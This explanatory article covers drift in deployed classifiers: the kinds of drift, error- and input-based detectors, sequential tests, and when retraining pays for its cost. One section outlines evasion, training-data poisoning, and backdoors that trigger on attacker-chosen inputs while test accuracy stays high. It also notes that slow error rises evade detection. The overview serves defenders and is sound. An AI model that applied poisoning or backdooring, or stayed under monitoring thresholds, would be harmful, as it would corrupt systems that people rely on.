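# Model drift and when a deployed classifier must be retrained

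## What drift is and how it affects a deployed classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a spam filter sorts messages into spam and good mail, and a hospital model sorts patients by whether they will probably need a bed. Developers collect examples whose right answers, or labels, are already known, and a training algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, or weights, until its outputs closely match the labels. The developers then freeze the weights and deploy the classifier on new inputs, and people or other programs act on its outputs.

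Before deployment, the developers set aside part of the data, usually at random, and measure the share of it that the classifier gets right, called the test accuracy. With 10,000 test examples and an accuracy of 97%, the margin of chance error is about a third of a percentage point either way. This margin covers only the chance variation in sampling from one source of data. It doesn't cover later changes in the mix of people the inputs come from or in the right answers, because the test contained no examples of them. Holzinger and Colletti (2026) point out in *Drift Happens*, a comparison of how well image and text models perform over time, that a model can score well on such a test and still fail on later data.

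### What can change

Drift is a change, relative to the training data, in the joint distribution P(X, Y), which gives the probability of each pairing of an input X with its correct label Y. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde et al., 2015) says that drift occurs between times t and u when P_t(X, Y) ≠ P_u(X, Y). The error rate of a frozen classifier f at time t is the sum of P_t(x, y) over all pairs where f(x) differs from y. Only P_t can change over time in that sum, so any lasting change in the error rate must come from the data.

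The joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

P(Y | X) is the probability of each label given the input, and P(X | Y) is the distribution of inputs within each class. The basic kinds of drift occur when one factor changes.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. *CaDrift* (2026), which describes a generator of artificial drifting data, gives the example of cars in changing weather, where a car in snow is still a car. The error rate can still rise, because a classifier is rarely equally accurate on all inputs. Suppose it misclassifies 2% of clear-weather photographs and 20% of snowy ones. If the share of snowy photographs rises from 5% to 40%, the overall error rate rises from 2.9% to 9.2%. A shift towards easier inputs would lower the error rate.

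Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays the same. For example, a larger share of a clinic's patients have influenza in winter than in summer, but the symptoms of influenza are the same.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the relation between inputs and correct labels. Webb and colleagues give the example of tax law, where the same facts about a taxpayer may no longer mean that the taxpayer complies after a reform. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) reports a case from American insurance records, in which the task was to predict which patients would receive a specialist consultation in hospital. Medicare stopped covering these consultations, and the share of patients with congestive heart failure who received one fell from 7.5% to 1.8%. A model from the year before would still have used heart failure as a strong predictor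 of a consultation.

These kinds overlap more than the formulas suggest. Webb and colleagues observe that P(Y) cannot change unless P(X) or P(Y | X) changes too. If a message's wording is ten times as common in spam as in good mail, and half of all mail is spam, then by Bayes' rule the message is spam with probability 10/11, or 91%. If only 5% of mail is spam, the probability falls to 10/29, or 34%. Label shift has changed P(Y | X) even though spam looks the same as before. It is therefore cleaner to reserve the name concept drift for changes in P(Y | X) that a change in class frequencies does not explain. Holzinger and Colletti write that the forms rarely occur in isolation in practice.

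A broken data feed can also look like drift. If an upstream fault sets every customer's age to zero, the recorded P(X) changes even though the customers have not. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, call this data corruption and distinguish it from drift because a model that adapts to it learns the fault.

### Abrupt, gradual and recurring drift

Drift also differs in pace. Abrupt drift replaces one distribution with another all at once, as when a new law takes effect. In gradual drift, the old and new distributions coexist for a while, and the new one supplies a growing share of the data. In the insurance records of Ji and colleagues, for example, laboratories switched formulas for estimating kidney function between 2017 and 2018, some earlier than others, so the records contained results from both formulas for a time. Many authors separate out incremental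 drift, in which a single distribution changes slightly at every step, as hairstyles do in a century of school portraits. Recurring drift brings an old distribution back. With seasonal drift, for instance, data from last December may be more useful this December than data from last month.

The boundaries between types of drift are less firm than their names suggest. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines a drift's width as the time between its start and end, which is zero for abrupt drift and positive for slower forms. This works if there are stable periods before and after the drift. Webb and colleagues object that many definitions assume such periods without saying so, and that when change never stops, a series of small abrupt drifts is hard to distinguish from one long drift. They propose measuring the size and duration of a change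 instead of only naming its type.

Authors' definitions of drift vary considerably. Webb and colleagues and the review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, whereas Sadeghian and colleagues use even the word "drift" alone only for changes in P(Y | X). The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) reports that "real drift" is used for a change in P(Y | X), and "virtual drift" or "data drift" for a change in P(X).

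"Model drift" is the loosest of these names. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of medical systems, uses it for the loss of performance itself. The name is misleading if read literally, because a frozen model does not change. Apart from any programmed randomness, it always gives the same output for the same input.

### When drift counts as harmful

Drift is harmful when it raises the classifier's error or the cost of its errors. These can come apart, and a spam filter shows how. Suppose the filter catches 95% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of good mail, and that spam then falls from half of all mail to a twentieth. This is pure label shift. Each of the two rates is an average within one class, so neither moves. The counts do:

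| Per 10,000 messages | Spam is 50% of mail | Spam is 5% of mail |
|---|---|---|
| Spam caught | 4,750 | 475 |
| Spam missed | 250 | 25 |
| Good mail delivered | 4,950 | 9,405 |
| Good mail flagged | 50 | 95 |
| Precision | 99.0% | 83.3% |
| Accuracy | 97.0% | 98.8% |

Precision, the share of flagged messages that are spam, falls from about 99% to 83%. One message in six in the spam folder is now good mail, up from about one in a hundred. But accuracy rises from 97% to 98.8%, because most mail is now good and the filter rarely flags good mail.

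Whether the drift did harm depends on how serious each kind of error is. If losing one good message is as bad as missing k pieces of spam, the total harm per 10,000 messages, measured in missed pieces of spam, was 250 + 50k before the drift and 25 + 95k after it. The second figure is higher whenever k exceeds 5. Someone who finds spam a nuisance and a lost job offer a disaster is therefore worse off, even though a mail provider that tracks only accuracy would record an improvement.

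The US Veterans Health Administration uses a classifier to score more than five million primary-care patients for their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the model's original weights to patient records from 2016 to 2020 and flagged the top tenth of scores. Over that period, the outcome fell from 3.76% of patients to 2.97%. Precision fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,000 more false alarms, while accuracy was 89.9% in both 2016 and 2020. Keeping the 2016 detection and false-alarm rates and changing only how common the outcome is gives a precision of about 14.9%, so the rarer outcome accounts for most of the fall. About 19 of the model's inputs had also shifted, but a version without the suspect inputs drifted just as much.

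A healthy accuracy figure can hide errors in a model's predicted probabilities as well as changes in class frequencies. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on emergency visits to one Western Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017, froze it, and tested it on visits from the next six years. Its accuracy was 81.4% on the early data and averaged 83.0% afterwards. But a hospital would use such a model to forecast how many beds it needs, by adding up the predicted probabilities of admission, and the average daily error of that forecast rose from almost zero to 7.4 beds. Part of that gap is normal, since any model fits its training data better than new data. Still, the probabilities had moved away from the true frequencies, and this didn't show up in the accuracy figure because accuracy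 depends only on whether each patient's probability falls on the correct side of a threshold.

### How common decay is

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) paired four standard types of model with 32 datasets and reported degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs. The data covered the weather in Basel, waiting times at outpatient clinics, flight delays at American airports and share prices. The researchers ran 20,000 simulated deployments. In each, they picked a date at random, trained a model on the preceding year, and divided its mean squared error some time later by its error at the time of training. A ratio that rises with the model's age is a sign of degradation.

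The 91% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, at least for classifiers. All four models are regressors, which predict a quantity such as tomorrow's temperature. Fifteen of the datasets cover airports and eleven cover shares, so the 128 pairs are far from independent. The paper also doesn't say how large a rise in error counted as degradation. On the other hand, the researchers strengthened the evidence by leaving out datasets with abrupt changes, where decay would be expected.

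The evidence from Vela and colleagues that models age differently on the same data has held up better. On one weather dataset, a neural network was accurate for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a simple linear model stayed accurate throughout. This supports the claim that a drift that ruins one model can barely affect another. Their broader conclusion that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift seems too strong, because a frozen model's expected error cannot rise unless P(X, Y) changes.

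*Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) points out that error can also rise because later data are noisier or harder to separate, in which case even an up-to-date model would do worse on them. Ji and colleagues had designed their study to avoid mistaking this for a shift. For each task, they trained one model on the previous year's data and another on the current year's, tested both on the current year, and counted a shift only if the newer model was clearly better. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

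Of 1,010 tasks, each a medical outcome in a given year between 2015 and 2020, 98 (9.7%) had shifted for the patient population as a whole. Sixty-two of those shifts were in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. A simple before-and-after check on the old model flagged 72 tasks, but a stricter test did not confirm 35 of them. The simple check also missed 61 of the 98 shifts. For example, it missed a shift in predicting colonoscopies in 2020 because the 2019 model scored higher than it had the year before, even though a new model scored higher still.

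Ji and colleagues also report that 93.0% of the tasks had shifted for some subgroup of patients. Their algorithm searched for patients on whom the older model did worse, so the figure shows that such a group nearly always exists but gives little indication of its size. The 9.7% figure may be low, because the models were only a year old and AUC depends only on ranking, so it would not reflect the loss of precision in the spam example.

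The losses grow over longer gaps. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) built imitations of commercial models that predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The worst model's AUC fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade. Holzinger and Colletti trained 21 image models to tell the sex of American school-leavers from portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. They trained each model on all portraits up to a certain year and tested it on later ones. Accuracy was 7 to 14 points lower on later years than on the training period. The convolutional networks, which pick out small local details, fell from about 93% to about 79%. A plain network with no built-in assumptions about image structure lost only 7 points, but it started at 69%. The details that best separate the classes in one period seem to go out of date fastest.

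The same researchers found much less decay in classifiers that sorted scientific preprints into seven subject categories. Most models lost about 3 points of AUC, and two lost 6.5 and 7.3. Classifiers decay much more on security data. *DRIFT* (2026) tested detectors for the throwaway domain names that malware generates to reach its operators. Detectors trained on 2023 data started with low error rates but degraded rapidly within one or two years.

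Decay rates vary too widely for operators to plan by a general rate. The rate depends on the task, the model, the model's age and the measure used, so operators monitor their own deployments with drift detectors, which are programs that watch a system's inputs or errors for change.

### Ways to update a classifier, and ways to attack one

Retraining means fitting the classifier again on an updated dataset, which may include old data. Unless stated otherwise, retraining starts from scratch rather than from the old weights. The training window is the span of past data used. Sadeghian and colleagues use a trailing window that drops the oldest data as new data come in, while Holzinger and Colletti keep everything up to the cutoff. Vela and colleagues found that a weather model trained on three months of data had larger seasonal swings in its error than one trained on a full year, but a longer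 window also includes more outdated data.

Fine-tuning is further training that starts from the existing weights. It usually needs less data and computing than training from scratch, and the result retains much of the old model. Incremental updating adjusts the deployed model slightly with each new labelled example or small batch.

All of these normally depend on correct answers for recent inputs, which come late. The time between a prediction and its correct answer is called the label delay. For the veterans' risk score, the delay is at least 90 days because the score predicts what will happen within 90 days.

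Drift in a hospital is not deliberate, but some changes in data are. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify attacks partly by the stage of a system's life at which they occur. In evasion, which happens while the system is in use, an attacker changes an input so that a fixed classifier gets it wrong. For example, a spammer misspells the words that would identify a message as spam, or someone alters a stop sign so that an image classifier labels it a speed limit sign. Evasion causes drift when many attackers adopt the same trick, because their inputs shift the incoming data.

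Poisoning happens earlier, during training, when an attacker alters or adds training data so that the resulting classifier makes errors. If a spam filter learns from its users' reports, for example, an attacker can use hundreds of accounts to report spam as good mail. Each retraining on new data gives the attacker another chance to do this.

A backdoor is a result of poisoning that makes a model err only on inputs with a trigger the attacker chose, such as a rare phrase or a small mark in the corner of an image. Researchers measure its strength by the attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. That rate can be close to 100% even when the classifier has excellent test accuracy, because ordinary test data do not contain the trigger.

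## Detecting drift that does harm

If the correct answers arrive soon after the predictions, an operator can detect harmful drift by recording a 1 for each wrong prediction and a 0 for each right one. The difficulty is telling a lasting rise in the error rate from a chance run of mistakes.

### Monitoring errors

Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced the classic rule for detecting harmful drift, the Drift Detection Method (DDM), in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004). After i predictions, DDM computes the error rate so far, p, and its standard deviation, s = √(p(1 − p)/i). It stores the values of p and s from when p + s was lowest as p_min and s_min. It issues a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and declares drift at p_min + 3s_min.

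Suppose a classifier has made 100 errors in its first 1,000 predictions. Then its error rate, p, is 10%, and the standard deviation of that rate, s, is about 0.95 percentage points. If p + s has never been lower, the warning level is 11.9% and the drift level is 12.8%. If the true error rate doubles to 20%, p + s will typically reach the warning level after about 106 more predictions and the drift level after about 240. The method of Gama and colleagues then trains a new model on only the examples that arrived between the warning and the alarm, about 130 here. If the error rate falls back after a warning, the method treats the warning as false and keeps the old model.

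Because p is an average over the whole record, a long stable history makes DDM slower. After 10,000 predictions with 10% errors, the same doubling takes about 640 predictions to trigger the alarm. DDM also works less well on gradual drift than on abrupt drift. On one artificial dataset with abrupt changes, it cut a neural network's final error rate from 35.1% to 0.2%. On the one dataset that Gama and colleagues describe as gradual, it cut the network's error rate only from 23.3% to 22.5%, although it cut a decision tree's from 20.5% to 10.9%.

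ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, is a 2007 method by Bifet and Gavaldà that avoids the dilution by discarding old data. It keeps a window of recent errors, cuts the window into an older and a newer part at many different points, and compares the error rates of the two parts. If they differ by more than a threshold, it declares drift and drops the older part. The basic threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values is likely to stray from its expected value:

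threshold = √( ½ × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ) )

Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of predictions in the two parts, n is their sum, and δ is the false-alarm probability the operator accepts at each step. The n inside the logarithm allows for the many possible cuts.

For two halves of 500 predictions each and a δ of 0.002, the logarithm is 14.5 and the threshold is √(0.002 × 14.5), or 0.17, so the error rates of the two halves must differ by 17 percentage points. If the error rate climbs steadily from 10% to 20% over the 1,000 predictions, it averages 12.5% in the first half and 17.5% in the second. ADWIN doesn't detect the change because the difference is only 5 points. With 5,000 predictions in each half, the threshold falls to 5.8 points, so ADWIN can eventually detect a modest but lasting rise, though only after the classifier has made many more errors.

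Implementations use a tighter bound based on the variance of the errors, which lowers the threshold when errors are rare. Slow drift is still a problem. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compares retraining policies in simulation. With δ set to 0.002, ADWIN triggered no retraining in 27 configurations with gradual drift. The classifier in those runs was also learning from every new example, which kept its error rate steady, so there was less harm to detect. When Dasari froze the model between retrainings, ADWIN did react to gradual drift, but it triggered only 30% of the retrainings allowed.

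### Monitoring inputs

According to *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023), labels are usually unavailable at the time of detection. DDM and ADWIN need labels to count errors. The alternative is to compare recent inputs with a sample of the training inputs.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the training data with recent data, one numerical feature at a time. For every possible value of the feature, it computes the share of each sample at or below that value. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 60% of the purchases in the training data were for $50 or less and only 45% of recent ones are, the statistic is at least 0.15.

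The population stability index, a standard tool in credit scoring, compares how two samples are distributed across a fixed set of bins. For each bin, the analyst multiplies the change in share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, then adds up the results. If a feature split customers 50/50 between two bins at training time and splits them 60/40 now, the index is 0.1 × ln(1.2) − 0.1 × ln(0.8), or about 0.04. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 indicates a minor change and a value above 0.25 a large one. The index measures the size of a change, whereas the p-value of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the strength of the evidence for any change.

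Applied feature by feature, both methods miss changes in how features occur together. Maximum mean discrepancy compares whole examples instead. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, use a version that scores the similarity of any two examples from 1, if they are identical, down towards 0 as they grow further apart. The squared discrepancy is then:

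average similarity within the old sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

The discrepancy between the two samples is close to zero if both come from the same distribution. To test whether a larger value could be due to chance, the analyst pools the examples, randomly reassigns them to the two samples many times, and recomputes the discrepancy each time. The p-value is the share of reassignments that produce a discrepancy at least as large as the original.

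A tiny p-value shows that the inputs have changed, but not that the classifier has become less accurate. While looking for suitable test data, Dasari screened the IEEE-CIS fraud dataset, which holds about 590,000 transactions with 428 features each. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests at the midpoint of the data found a shift in 190 of the features at p < 0.001, when chance alone would be expected to produce fewer than one. Yet the loss of performance was either absent or inconsistent, depending on which periods Dasari compared.

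Sample size may be part of the explanation. With 295,000 transactions on each side, a gap of half a percentage point between the cumulative shares is enough to reach p < 0.001. A large shift in a feature can also be harmless if the classifier gives that feature little weight or if the change affects only inputs that are easy to classify.

Monitoring errors worked no better on the same data. In 51 of 54 calibration runs, ADWIN's false alarms used up the whole retraining allowance before the drift was supposed to begin. Dasari says the record of errors is volatile because fraud is rare, making up 3.5% of the transactions. Alternatively, fraud may come in bursts, in which case the error rate really did change, but only briefly.

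Concept drift can also ruin a classifier without changing the distribution of the inputs. In one of the artificial datasets of Gama and colleagues, the inputs are points scattered evenly over a square, and a point's class depends on whether it lies below a sine curve. Later the two classes swap, so a classifier that had learned the curve perfectly would misclassify every point. No test on the inputs alone could detect this, because the points are still scattered evenly over the square.

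Input monitoring is more useful in fields where unfamiliar inputs usually mean more errors. Malware detection is one, because malware writers keep modifying their code to evade it. Berruz Chungata and colleagues retrained malware classifiers only when one of three input-based detectors signalled drift. They retrained less often than if they had done so at every interval, and accuracy was comparable.

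### Estimating accuracy without labels

An operator wants to know the classifier's current accuracy. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that it cannot be determined from unlabelled data without assumptions about the drift. Even someone who knew the training distribution P(X, Y) and the exact current P(X) could work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if the assumptions left a single possible current P(Y | X).

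Unlabelled data alone may not show whether drift has made a classifier better or worse. Suppose half of a spam filter's training messages are spam, and the word "offer" appears in 90% of spam and 30% of good mail. If the filter flags every message with this word, its error rate is 20%. Later, the share of messages with the word falls from 60% to 42%. If this is label shift, spam has fallen from 50% to 20% of all mail, and the error rate has risen to 26%. If it is covariate shift, the probability of spam is still 75% for a message with the word and 12.5% for one without it, so the error rate has fallen to about 18%. The unlabelled messages are the same in both cases. Garg and colleagues construct a similar case from two overlapping bell curves and prove that the two error rates differ for every classifier.

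An operator who has good reason to assume a particular kind of drift can estimate the classifier's current error rate. Under covariate shift, the operator reweights the known error rate for each kind of input by how common that kind has become. In the earlier example of photographs, the operator would need only the new share of snowy ones, and no new labels. This works only if the labelled data cover every kind of input that now arrives, because without labelled snowy photographs the operator would have no error rate for them to reweight.

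Garg and colleagues also propose a practical estimator, average thresholded confidence, based on the classifier's confidence in each prediction. If the classifier gets 3% of held-out examples wrong, the operator finds the confidence level below which 3% of those examples fall. If 8% of later inputs fall below that level, the estimated error rate is 8%. On a range of image and text benchmarks, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method relies on the unproved assumption that confidence falls as errors rise. That assumption fails for the points around the sine curve, where the classifier is exactly as confident after the classes swap as before, so the estimated error rate stays near zero while the true one is 100%.

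### Testing for harm continuously

Labels solve this problem, but checking them repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If a test has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the operator runs it every day on that day's data, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 days is 63%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a related case. They allowed a 10% chance of error and recomputed a standard confidence limit as the sample grew to 1,000 observations. The share of runs with a false alarm soon passed 10%, even though nothing had changed. Dividing the 10% among the checks prevents this but makes the test much less sensitive.

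Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that ignores harmless drift and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen δ, however long monitoring lasts. The operator chooses a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points, and a measure of error, which can weight some mistakes more heavily than others. The test uses held-out data to compute an upper limit on the error at training time. It uses labels that arrive after deployment to compute a lower limit on the current error that holds at all times simultaneously. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance. In one simulation with 1,000 held-out examples, the upper limit was about 2.5 points above the measured error. With that margin and a 5-point tolerance, a classifier with a measured error of 10% would trigger an alarm when the lower limit passed 17.5%.

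A betting argument gives limits that hold at all times. Suppose the operator wants an alarm if the error rate exceeds 15%. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets part of it on each prediction being wrong, at odds that would be fair if the error rate were 15%. If the true rate is 15% or less, the gambler has no expected gain, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. Setting the alarm at $20 therefore keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%.

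The same argument shows how quickly an alarm can come. A gambler who chooses the best stakes typically reaches $20 after about 42 predictions if the true error rate is 30%, and after about 330 if it is 20%. A real test takes longer because nobody knows the best stakes in advance. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, derive a similar relationship for a related detector, whose expected delay is shorter when the error rate rises more. Small increases take longest to detect, which helps an attacker who wants to stay below the threshold.

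Podkopaev and Ramdas tried their test on a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. They fed the network digits with motion blur, with a zigzag line across them, or moved within the frame. All three changes are easy to see, but only moving the digits, arguably the least harmful change to a human reader, consistently triggered the alarm.

They also examined an earlier proposal by Vovk and colleagues to retrain whenever the data stop behaving like independent draws from one distribution. In the first of two simulations of slow label shift, one class grew from 10% to 45% of the data, which did little harm. In the second, it grew from 50% to 85%, which did a lot. The evidence of change built up in much the same way in both, even though the statistic used to measure it relied on the true labels.

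The paper's own test tracks the average error since monitoring began, so when the data keep changing, a long good record can hide recent failures. If the error rate jumps to 30% after 10,000 predictions at 10%, the average takes another 3,333 predictions to reach 15%. One remedy is to start a new test at every step and act on the first alarm from any of them. The guarantee then becomes an average of at least 1/δ steps before a false alarm. With a δ of 0.05 that could be as few as 20 steps, so the operator needs a much smaller δ, which delays real alarms.

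### When labels are late or scarce

Podkopaev and Ramdas's test also works with labels that arrive late, but late labels delay the alarm. Suppose a hospital's model makes 100 predictions a day, each label takes 90 days to arrive, and the test needs 330 labelled cases from after a change to detect it. The alarm comes about 93 days after the change, and the model makes about 9,300 predictions in that time.

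Using each label as soon as it comes in would not help. With the veterans' risk score, a patient who goes into hospital on day 10 produces a positive label on day 10, while a patient who stays well produces a negative label only on day 90. All the early labels are therefore positive, and an error rate computed from them is a poor estimate of the error rate across all patients.

Because labels arrive late, Sadeghian and colleagues compute accuracy only up to the latest prediction whose label should have arrived, but they check the inputs up to the present. An input check can therefore catch a broken data feed at once. It can also help identify the cause of a rise in errors, because a detector that monitors only errors may not distinguish corrupted data from real drift.

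Another approach is to predict the errors. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to estimate the size of the first model's error from the input alone. They use labelled data to choose a cutoff above which a case counts as a probable large error, and run a sequential test on the share of cases above it. The second model doesn't need to be very accurate, because it only has to rank most large errors above most small ones. On four datasets, it explained less than 30% of the variation in error. The cutoff still caught 40% to 90% of the large errors, and in simulated deployment usually less than a quarter of the flagged cases were false positives.

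These simulations suited the method because the researchers had removed certain groups from the first model's training data and then gradually brought them back, so the new errors occurred among recognisable inputs. Their limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that wrongly flagged cases do not become more common after deployment. They report only small violations of this assumption in realistic settings. The limit does not cover missed drift. If the classes swap on either side of the sine curve, the second model's estimates don't change and no alarm sounds.

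A small number of true labels removes the need for such assumptions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines them with artificial labels from another model. Suppose the classifier's error, measured against the artificial labels, is 12% on a large batch of unlabelled inputs. On a small labelled sample, its error is 13% against the artificial labels but 16% against the true ones. The artificial labels therefore understate the error by 3 points on that sample, and adding those points to the batch estimate gives 15%. This correction is right on average, however poor the artificial labels are, as long as the labelled cases are a random sample of current inputs. An operator whose labels normally take months to arrive would have to pay someone to label a random sample promptly.

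The combined method raises an alarm only modestly sooner than a test that uses only labelled data. Zhang and colleagues tested both on photographs with increasing noise, supplying one labelled and fifteen unlabelled images at each step. The average error passed the tolerated level at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labelled-only test at about step 800, while a method without labels raised none during the experiment. In a second test, on a language model that answered questions, the error passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500 and the labelled-only test at about step 530. Better artificial labels led to earlier alarms, at step 450 with the strongest labelling model compared with step 509 with the weakest. The default setting allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a system whose alarms lead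 to expensive repairs, but a stricter setting would delay the alarms further.

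## When retraining is worth its cost

When a drift alarm indicates that a classifier's errors have risen, retraining may still waste money because the new model may be only slightly better than the old one. The decision depends on what retraining costs, how many errors the new model would avoid, what each error costs, and how long the new model will be in use.

### The break-even condition

Retraining pays for itself if:

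errors avoided per day × cost per error × days in service > cost of retraining

Suppose a company's classifier makes 100,000 predictions a day and drift has raised its error rate to 3.0%. A retrained model with an error rate of 2.2% would make 800 fewer errors a day. If each error costs $0.50, that saves $400 a day, so a $6,000 retraining pays for itself once the new model has been in service for 15 days. If training, testing and deploying the model takes three days, the company breaks even 18 days after it decides to retrain.

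A retrained model's days in service end when the company replaces it or when another change in the data makes it obsolete. If customers behave unusually during a one-week sale, a model retrained at the start of the sale is useful for only four days. It saves $1,600 in that time, which is $4,400 less than the retraining cost.

The new model's error rate on current data, 2.2% in this example, is the hardest of these numbers to know in advance. It can be higher than the old model's error rate at launch if the task has become harder. If the old model started at 2.0% and the company assumes retraining will restore that rate, it will expect to save $500 a day when the actual saving would be $400.

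A company can test whether retraining is worthwhile by training a trial model on recent data and comparing it with the deployed model on the newest labelled examples, which are kept out of training. Computing is often a small part of the total cost, so the company can pay for the trial first and spend the rest only if the new model is clearly better. The comparison needs many labelled examples. If exactly one of the models is correct on 2% of inputs, an accuracy difference of 0.8 percentage points has a margin of error of about 0.9 points with 1,000 test examples and about 0.3 points with 10,000.

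When some errors are worse than others, as in the earlier spam example, the operator should count each kind at its own cost.

### How often to retrain under steady drift

Drift often continues after a retraining, so the company also has to decide how often to retrain. Let the excess loss be the daily cost of the errors that the deployed model makes beyond those of a model trained on that day's data. Suppose it is zero just after a retraining and then grows by s dollars per day, every day. If the company retrains every T days, the excess loss climbs from 0 to sT and averages sT/2. Each retraining costs C, which adds C/T per day. The average daily cost is therefore:

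C/T + sT/2

A longer interval lowers C/T and raises sT/2. The total is smallest where its derivative, −C/T² + s/2, is zero, which gives the best interval:

T = √(2C/s)

With C = $6,000 and s = $20, the best interval is √600, or 24.5 days. Other intervals compare as follows:

| Days between retrainings | Retraining cost per day | Average excess loss per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $857 | $70 | $927 |
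| 12 | $500 | $120 | $620 |
| 24.5 | $245 | $245 | $490 |
| 30 | $200 | $300 | $500 |
| 49 | $122 | $490 | $612 |
| 90 | $67 | $900 | $967 |

Retraining once a month costs only 2% more than retraining at the best interval, but retraining once a week costs almost twice as much. Rough estimates are good enough for this formula. If the company misjudges C by a factor of four, its interval is wrong by a factor of two, but its total cost is only 25% above the minimum.

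At the best interval, the excess loss accumulated since the last retraining, sT²/2, equals the cost of a retraining, C. This suggests retraining once the accumulated excess loss reaches C, a rule that doesn't require an estimate of s. Under steady drift, the rule gives the same 24.5 days.

Under irregular drift, the rule costs at most twice as much as the best schedule in hindsight, as long as an older model is never better than a newer one. Each cycle costs 2C, with C in excess loss and C for retraining. Any other schedule either retrains during that cycle, which costs C, or uses a model at least as old throughout, which adds at least C in excess loss. Recurring drift breaks this guarantee because an old model can again outperform a newer one.

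Delays add to the cost without changing the best interval. If a model's newest training data are already three days old when it goes into service, its excess loss starts at 3s instead of zero, which adds $60 a day at any interval. A label delay of 90 days would add $1,800 a day, far more than the $490 in the table, so a company with that delay would gain more from faster labels than from a better schedule.

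The formula doesn't apply to a single abrupt change. In that case the excess loss jumps and then stays level, so whether to retrain depends on the break-even condition. Retraining again has little benefit once the new model has enough data.

### What to include in the cost

In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) include in the cost C not only computing but also the work of collecting and cleaning data, the experts who deploy and maintain the model, and the added risk of a new deployment. The company's $6,000 might consist of 4,000 new labels at $1 each, $300 of computing, and $1,700 of staff time for validation and deployment. Labels that the company has already bought to monitor errors don't count, because it would have paid for them anyway. A 2% chance of deploying a faulty model that does $50,000 of damage adds $1,000 to the expected cost.

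In medicine, regulatory approval can add to the cost of retraining. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA said that under its usual approach a manufacturer would need a new premarket submission for a software change that significantly affected a device's performance, safety or effectiveness. Retraining that is worth its cost could easily be such a change, since its purpose is to change performance.

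A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get approval for planned changes in advance. According to FDA slides, the plan has three parts: a description of the intended modifications, a protocol for carrying them out, and an assessment of their impact. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gives these plans legal force. In the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff explained that a manufacturer doesn't need a supplemental application for a change consistent with an authorised plan. The agency's current recommendations are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

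Suppose each approval costs $40,000, which raises C to $46,000. The interval formula then gives a best interval of 68 days instead of 24.5, and an average daily cost of $1,356 instead of $490. A plan that covers retraining would bring both figures back down, although the manufacturer would have to prepare the plan once and still validate every new model.

### Estimating the cost of an outdated model

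To use any of these rules, an operator needs an estimate of the excess loss. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, propose one method, the Cost-Aware Retraining Algorithm (CARA). Its main idea is that errors matter only if they affect the inputs that users submit. In their example, an estate agency's customers ask only about mansions. If the prices of studio flats change, the agency's model will be out of date, but retraining it would hardly help these customers.

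CARA processes data in batches. Each batch contains some labelled examples and some queries, which are inputs without labels that the model has to classify. For each query, CARA scores every labelled example by its similarity to the query, from 1 for an identical example down towards 0 for a distant one. The staleness of the model for that query is:

(sum of the similarities of the examples that the model gets wrong) / (number of labelled examples in the batch)

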